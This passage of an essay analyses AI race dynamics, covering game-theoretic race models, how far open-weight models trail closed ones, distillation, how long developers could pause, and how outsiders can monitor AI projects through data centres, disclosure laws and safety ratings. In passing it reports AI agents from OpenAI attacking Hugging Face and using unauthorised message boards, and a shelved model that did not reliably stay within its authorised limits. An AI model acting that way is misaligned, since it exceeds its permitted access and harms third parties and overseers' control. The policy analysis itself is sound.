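Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but leave out some of the steps. The formula assumes that the follower never takes so few precautions that it would be worse off winning than losing, although the rules also allow less safe equilibria in which it does.

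With a lead of *D* = 0.2 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 0.8. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.6.

A lead of 0.2 means the leader could take a fifth of all possible precautions and still tie with a rival that took none. For example, if complete precautions would delay a project by 20 months, a lead of 0.2 would be four months.

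The formula supports Bostrom's worry if publishing code leaves enmity unchanged. At *e* = 1, halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the probability of disaster from 0.8 to 0.9. But Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. If sharing halved both the lead and the enmity, *D*/*e* and the probability of disaster would stay the same. In this version of the model, openness makes a disaster more likely only if it reduces the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity.

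### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. In one case, each team knows only its own capability. In another, no team knows any capability, including its own. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
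| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% chance of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

They called this "the curse of too much information". A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are has to choose one safety level for every situation. But a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close will cut its precautions to stay ahead.

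Secrecy can't produce the first column, the safest, because a company that hides its work still knows roughly how good it is. Closed development is closer to the middle column. Whether that is safer than the last column depends on the conditions. Secrecy is safer in the third row and less safe in the second, where the teams mind losing less. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements.

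With *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and full information, going from two teams to five also raises the chance of disaster, from 67% to 83%, because the top two are likely to be closer together. Publishing code could bring in new competitors as well as help existing ones.

### Later models and an experiment

Other assumptions give a less gloomy picture. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race as a series of rounds. Safe teams spend resources on precautions and move slowly, while unsafe teams move faster but risk a disaster that harms only themselves. In a short race, teams that ignore safety tend to win, but their choice conflicts with the good of society only under some conditions. In a long race, society would even gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. If published code brought teams closer to the finish, it might turn a long race into a short one, though this is an extension of the model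 and not one of its results.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues with a promise by companies to donate much of any enormous profits from AI. Companies in the model gain from making this promise in a wide range of cases, and they rarely want to back out after learning each other's capabilities. The promise could therefore offset some of the harm that information causes in the original model.

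The results above are calculations about ideal players, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave. Participants in three groups, each with a different maximum risk, chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Unsafe choices depended more on how the race was going than on the level of risk or participants' general attitude to risk. This fits the idea that people neglect safety because of their position in a race, although participants in an experiment have far less at stake than a company or a government.

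### Sharing code and sharing news of progress

Openness can affect a race in two ways. Published code or weights can narrow the real gap between developers, and news of a developer's progress changes what its rivals believe about the gap.

The effect of openness also depends on who publishes. Bostrom worried about a leader giving away its advantage, but most developers who now publish weights are behind the leader. In the full-information case of the race model, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. If a team in fourth or fifth place publishes everything, that affects the leader's safety only if the second team can use the published work to get closer to the leader.

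The race between the leading closed developers is already very close, even though they keep their weights and training code private. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which all scored between 155.3 and 156.6. Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model from late January, scored 148.2.

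### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-closed lag is how long the best open-weight model takes to match the capabilities of the best closed model. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged about three months, or seven ECI points. For models released since January 2026, it found an average of four months, or eight points. The increase is small and both periods are fairly short, so it doesn't establish a trend, but it doesn't support claims that the gap is vanishing either.

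The lag is hard to measure to the nearest month. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, at about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two could be equally capable.

*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla used METR's measurements of the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla calculated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Epoch's figures show no such convergence, so this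 forecast needs more evidence.

A more recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

For safety, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the average lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a whole network, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

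That apparent catch-up may not have lasted. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open models would make similar jumps. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. He used Epoch's index of hacking ability rather than AISI's tests, so we can't tell from the two estimates whether the lag grew.

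| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
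| CAISI, May 2026 | Five areas, with some private tests (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may train on public questions or tune their models to do well on similar ones. The analysis also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, because testers often rent open Chinese models from outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy could make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided that problem by running DeepSeek's model itself and still found a lag twice as long as Epoch's average.

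All these figures compare public releases. A closed developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so its real lead over open developers is probably longer.

### Copying without the code

Open and closed developers differ in more than secrecy, so the lag between them doesn't measure what secrecy achieves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points to computing power as the largest difference. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese open-weight developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. One might expect a developer with so much less computing power to trail by much more than four months, so something must be helping it keep up.

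Part of the explanation is that ideas spread even when code isn't published. Researchers change jobs, gossip and read papers. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies built their own reasoning models within months, some with much less computing power. A rival can decide where to focus its effort just from knowing that something works. Epoch AI doubts that this favours poorer developers much, because richer ones can copy ideas too, and more easily when the poorer developer has published its model.

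Distillation helps the leading developers less than those behind them, who have a stronger model to learn from. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody outside the companies has been able to check this fully, and the accusation came from a competitor. If it is true, the amount of text would have been large enough to matter. Epoch AI reports an estimate that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models.

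Those smaller models also show the limits of distillation. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A model with 32 billion weights that had learned from R1's answers scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. Epoch AI cautiously guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed severalfold, but not by the full factor of ten.

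Keeping code and weights private does little to prevent distillation, although a developer can look for suspicious accounts, offer its strongest model only to selected customers, or have its models refuse certain questions. Such refusals might explain why Kimi K3 came close to the American leaders on general benchmarks but was far behind on hacking. When UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software, it never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a competitor would have trouble collecting good examples to train on. If that is the explanation, safeguards on a closed model can also slow the spread of a dangerous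 skill.

### What computing power still prevents

A rival with a leader's complete training code would still have to train the model. If the leader's training run took three months, an example Epoch AI uses, a developer with a tenth of the computing power would need two and a half years to repeat it at the same efficiency. To finish sooner, it would have to train a smaller model or find a method that needs less computation.

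Published training code would help the leading companies most, since they can afford to use it at once. If Google published the code for its best model, OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt anything useful in their next training run, while a university could read the code but do little else with it. That would tighten the race among the leading companies, which is the race Bostrom worried about.

Running a published model takes far less computing power than training one, but few people can run the largest models themselves. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top of a widely used index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. People limited to one machine are therefore further behind than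 the headline lag of four months suggests.

This barrier is lower than it looks because people can rent models and because smaller models keep improving. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they roughly matched. The company hosting a rented model could notice misuse, but the original developer has no control over that company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's earlier performance within a year.

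A person also doesn't need much computing power to do harm with one model, so computing power limits who can misuse the last leading model much less than it limits who can compete to build the next one. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### How long closed developers could pause

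In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators and called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of development. The obvious objection is that developers who ignored such an agreement would catch up.

The lag sets a rough limit on how long closed developers can slow down before open developers catch up. If the lag is *L* months, and closed developers slow to a fraction *f* of their former speed while open developers carry on as before, open developers catch up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. With a four-month lag, that takes four months if closed developers halt completely, eight if they slow to half speed, and 16 if they slow to three-quarters speed. Using CAISI's figure of eight months for the lag would double these times.

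A four-month lead may be too short, because the team in Bostrom's example needed six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI. On CAISI's estimate, that team would have just enough time.

The calculation probably overestimates how fast open developers would progress during a pause, when they would have no new closed models to distil and fewer new ideas to copy. Epoch AI observes that both methods help a developer catch up but not overtake. Once open developers caught up, they would have to find the next improvements themselves, with much less computing power than the companies that had paused. The limit is also less strict if closed developers pause only their releases and continue safety work on stronger models they have already trained.

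It is much harder for one company to pause alone, because its closest rivals are other closed developers. Several of them released models within a month of each other that were almost equally capable on Epoch's index, so a company that stopped could fall behind in weeks. Open-weight developers therefore set the limit on a pause only if the closed developers, including those in China, agree to slow down together.

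### Fear of being behind

People who want less secrecy can accept much of this and still argue that closed development also worsens the race, because developers and governments that can't see a rival's progress may assume the rival is far ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the dangers in public. It adds that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

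Secrecy can make a weak rival look strong, as Soviet secrecy did during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was well ahead. Better information ended the scare, but the American build-up continued for years.

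The original race model can't represent this kind of mistake, because the teams in it never misjudge the odds. If people take more risks when they fall behind, as the 2026 experiment suggests, they will probably also do so when they wrongly believe they are behind.

Fear can also spread from one side to the other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race, so the country can't treat the opponent's choice as fixed. The paper makes this argument against the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Restraint could make the opponent less likely to race only if the opponent could see it.

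Openness can cause alarm as well as calm it. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared this estimate with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later and took the model as a sign of how quickly an American lead could shrink. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that such progress showed the United States should not slow itself down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

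Five days after the Axios article, the British and American institutes published their tests of Kimi K3. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Amodei's estimate had been about hacking, but the alarm came from general benchmarks. The institutes' tests, which didn't require the weights, corrected the impression those benchmarks had given.

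## Whether outsiders can monitor projects that publish little

The British and American institutes could correct the alarm over Kimi K3 because Moonshot had already opened the model to users. Many projects give outsiders less evidence. Outsiders need different kinds of evidence to tell whether such a project exists, how capable its systems are and how carefully its staff run it. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre but not whether anyone inside runs safety tests, and outsiders have to know a company exists before they can read its safety policy.

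### Projects that nobody had seen

In their 2020 survey of AGI projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues looked back at 2017 and identified some projects that even a perfect search that year would have missed. Of the 70 projects they knew to have been active in 2017, six were not publicly visible at the time: Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. The Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, showed that all six websites went up after 2017, but the sites themselves or other information gave earlier starting dates for the projects.

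Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six projects active in 2020 were also not yet visible. The true number is probably higher, because their method counts a hidden project only if it later becomes public. It misses projects that were secret in 2017 and either remained secret in 2020 or closed without becoming public. If a share *h* of hidden projects becomes public within three years, the number hidden in 2017 was 6/*h*, which is 12 if *h* is a half and 24 if it is a quarter. Nobody knows *h*, and it is probably lowest for secret military programmes. The survey also searched only in English.

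Outsiders seem to overlook mostly small projects. Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 list, 37 had no more than about 15 full-time staff and the other two were medium-sized. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the 2017 survey may have found all of the larger projects. But both surveys could have missed a large project that was deliberately secret.

The survey also found 39 other groups that said they were working on AGI but showed little or no sign of doing so, and some may have used the term to attract attention. Anyone who counted projects by their announcements would therefore include many that barely exist.

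### Signals that need no cooperation

A project that trains large neural networks needs chips, electricity, money and skilled people. Outsiders can look for all of these without the project's help.

| Signal | What outsiders can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power supply and permits | Where someone is building a large AI data centre and roughly how much computing it could do | Who uses the chips, and for what |
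| Chip purchases | Who is acquiring computing power | Smuggled, resold and rented chips |
| Funding | A start-up with a lot of money and no product | Projects that a parent company or government pays for itself |
| Hiring | A project's rough size and the skills it wants | Staff who move within a company, and work that AI now does |

The physical signals are the best developed. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the first version of Epoch AI's public data center database, which covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

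Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier work, then study the images together with permits and company statements. They use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is especially useful because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The amount of cooling therefore indicates how much power a site can use, and dividing that by the power each chip needs gives a rough number of chips. TechSpot reports that the researchers also used permits for gas turbines. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they estimated that the company had spent $18 billion on construction and the site drew about 691 megawatts.

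Other people can check only some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis, a research company, sells a similar model to businesses but does not publish it.

Epoch's database still covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. Even at a site it covers, a photograph of the roof doesn't show whether the chips are running experiments, training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whether the owner has rented them to someone else.

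A dangerous training run could also be much smaller than the site that hosts it. California's disclosure law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would therefore take about 32,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly a fifteenth of the estimate for Prometheus. A company could fit such a run into a small part of a large site, or into an ordinary data centre that nobody was watching.

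Chip sales help outsiders monitor projects that publish little, because a few companies make almost all advanced AI chips and their largest customers report what they spend. But chips can change hands after the first sale. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months despite American export controls. A project can also rent computing power instead of buying chips.

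Safe Superintelligence is visible because it has raised billions of dollars, which investors, journalists and competitors notice. When DeepSeek began in 2023, its founder's hedge fund paid for it, so there was no such fundraising to notice. Outsiders learned about it mainly from the models and papers it published. If it had kept those private, it could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Fitzgerald and colleagues used LinkedIn, where people list their jobs, to estimate the size of projects that did not name their staff. This method works less well when a large company moves its own employees to a new project. It will also become less reliable as AI systems take over more research, because a project could grow without hiring anyone.

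Outsiders can also learn from a sudden silence. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. But this inference works only if a field used to publish openly. The leading AI companies have published so little for several years that outsiders would hardly notice another silence.

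### The gap between internal and public models

Outsiders usually judge a company by the models it has released. This can mislead them, because its staff may be using a much stronger unreleased model, a practice known as internal deployment.

OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model seven months later, in March 2023. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on an older and weaker model than GPT-4. If open models trail released closed models by four months, a seven-month delay before release would put them about 11 months behind the models companies have internally. Seven months may be unusually long, and companies now release models more often, but outsiders can seldom tell when a company's staff began to use a model.

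OpenAI gave the public an unusually clear view of this gap on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Mathematicians could therefore check these results without having access to the model or trusting OpenAI, so they are much better evidence than a benchmark score the company reports about itself.

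The manuscripts still gave only a partial picture of the model. Outsiders can't tell from a collection of successes how often the model fails or how much computing power it needed. Skill in mathematics is also weak evidence about whether the same model can hack into computers or deceive its developers. OpenAI chose which ability to show and had no obligation to show any.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving the release seems responsible, but it also meant that outsiders could not test a model that its own developer considered unsafe to release. The decision doesn't necessarily stop OpenAI's own staff from using the model.

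Companies can also release a model to only a few customers. Anthropic gave Mythos to only a handful of trusted organisations in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Most people therefore had to rely on Anthropic's description, the few outsiders with access, and software maintainers' fixes for flaws the model had found.

A company's public record, including the models it has released, shows the minimum it can do. Estimates of its computing power can suggest what else might be possible, but two companies with equally large data centres may get very different results.

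### Grading companies on what they disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a regular attempt to judge how carefully companies develop AI. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The indicators include whether independent experts could test a model before release and how well a company protects employees who report problems.

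The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions, including three on internal deployment. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in the areas they knew well. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

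| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F | No |
| xAI | F | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

The four companies that did not answer the survey also rank in the bottom four. They may be less careful, but the Index can't establish that. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so not answering directly lowers a company's grade. A careful company that published nothing would probably score about as badly as a careless one.

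The institute also could not verify companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were true. It could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose this.

OpenAI's case shows how much this method can miss. The Index, released on 7 July, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. Four days later, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training began in May, within the period the Index covered. The experts could not have learned this from public documents.

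The Index is more useful for tracking what companies say they will do. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. They could tell because the companies had published both the old and new versions. Published documents also showed that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. For Google DeepMind, the experts could not work out which internal body, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

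Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open developers (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argued that businesses that download its models can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of powerful companies. The complaint has some merit. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about publishing code or weights, though one counts access to models among the ways a company can support outside researchers. Another covers whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which an open-weight developer can hardly do. But Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models, and it received an F in five of the six areas, including governance.

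Axios also noted that several of the experts have strong concerns about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence. A reader who disagrees with the statement can reasonably ignore this indicator, but the evidence on testing and governance is still useful.

### What the law makes developers disclose

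Companies can legally decline a survey. Disclosure laws are harder to ignore, but much of the information they require goes only to officials.

| Law | Which developers it covers | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Technical documentation on request, notice of the most powerful models, and reports of serious incidents | A summary of the training data and a list of the most powerful models |
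| California's SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; many duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Safety frameworks, a report on each newly released model, and anonymised yearly summaries of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, defined much as in California | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety frameworks and yearly reports from a new state office |

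The EU law can help officials find projects as well as review them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model before its training ends. But the duties apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, and generally not to models that a company uses only internally, unless that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights.

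The Act partly exempts open-source models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free licence and publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use. The developer then doesn't have to prepare information for businesses that build on the model, or the technical documentation that closed developers must give regulators on request. It must still follow copyright rules and publish a summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

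This exemption makes sense for what anyone can learn from the weights. It makes less sense for the training process, because the Act does not require the developer to publish its training code. A model could therefore qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition, and regulators might know less about its training than about a closed competitor's.

California's law has no exemption for open models and, unusually, directly addresses internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a public records request. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, so the law doesn't require one for a shelved model.

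The revenue threshold leaves another gap. As long as Safe Superintelligence and its affiliates earn less than $500 million a year, California does not require the company to publish a safety framework or send summaries about internal use, even if it trains an extremely large model. It would still have to report critical incidents if it crossed the computing threshold.

Thresholds based on computing power can also miss efficient developers. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet R1 came close to the best American models of the time on several benchmarks.

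Other laws require audits as well as disclosure, as Illinois will from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company's reports are accurate, but a regulator who only receives the reports has to take much of their content on trust.

### When the news comes three months late

Incident reports are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. In June 2026, there was an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not receive a report of it until September. For about three months, the officials responsible for the portal could not use that report to look for damage, warn anyone or fix a weakness.

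None of the laws above would clearly have shortened the wait. They require reports to officials in Europe, California and New York, but they don't guarantee that a foreign government will hear promptly about an incident on its own systems. California also defines a critical safety incident fairly narrowly. The definition covers loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured, but it may not cover an intrusion that harms nobody.

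A reporting deadline, even one of 24 hours, also does not make a developer discover an incident sooner. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the time OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents would not have counted.

Victims can sometimes discover an intrusion first, as Hugging Face did, and they don't need the developer's code, weights or cooperation. But they can detect only what happens on their own computers, and a small organisation may lack the skill to recognise an intrusion by an AI agent.

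### Easier to see into, but more numerous

Publishing code and weights lets outsiders see more of a project, but it also makes monitoring harder because more people can start projects of their own. Some of these will be small and anonymous, and someone who copies a project's code doesn't have to tell anyone. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 37 countries with people working on AGI but could not determine the true number, partly because anyone anywhere can contribute to open code. They thought it might be much larger.

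The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose there are ten closed projects and outsiders overlook 10% of them, leaving one unseen. If published code raises the number of projects to 100 and outsiders overlook only 5%, five are unseen. In general, if the number of projects grows *k*-fold, the share that outsiders overlook has to fall to 1/*k* of what it was to keep the number of unseen projects the same.

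How much this matters depends on whether those extra projects could build an AGI. If AGI needs vast computing power, most of them could not, however good their code. The few that could would need large data centres, which outsiders can find from satellite images and power supplies. Openness would then help monitoring more than it hurt, because the hard part would be learning what happens inside a few known companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues similarly suggested, based on the range of project sizes, that policymakers might do best to concentrate on the larger projects.

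If AGI needs little computing power, the growth in the number of projects matters more. A group with a good idea and a few rented servers would not appear in any database of data centres, and disclosure laws with high thresholds would not apply to it. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that a small, underfunded group might get lucky and build the first AGI. Published code would make that more likely.

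The evidence so far favours the first possibility, because the most capable models have come from organisations with a lot of computing power. But a small group might be able to build an AGI if all it took was a model with open weights, better software and a little fine-tuning.

The computing power needed for a given ability also falls over time. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for five years, a training run that takes 32,000 chips today would take fewer than 200. Outsiders watching large data centres could then find the first AGI project but miss later ones, especially if the first had published its code.
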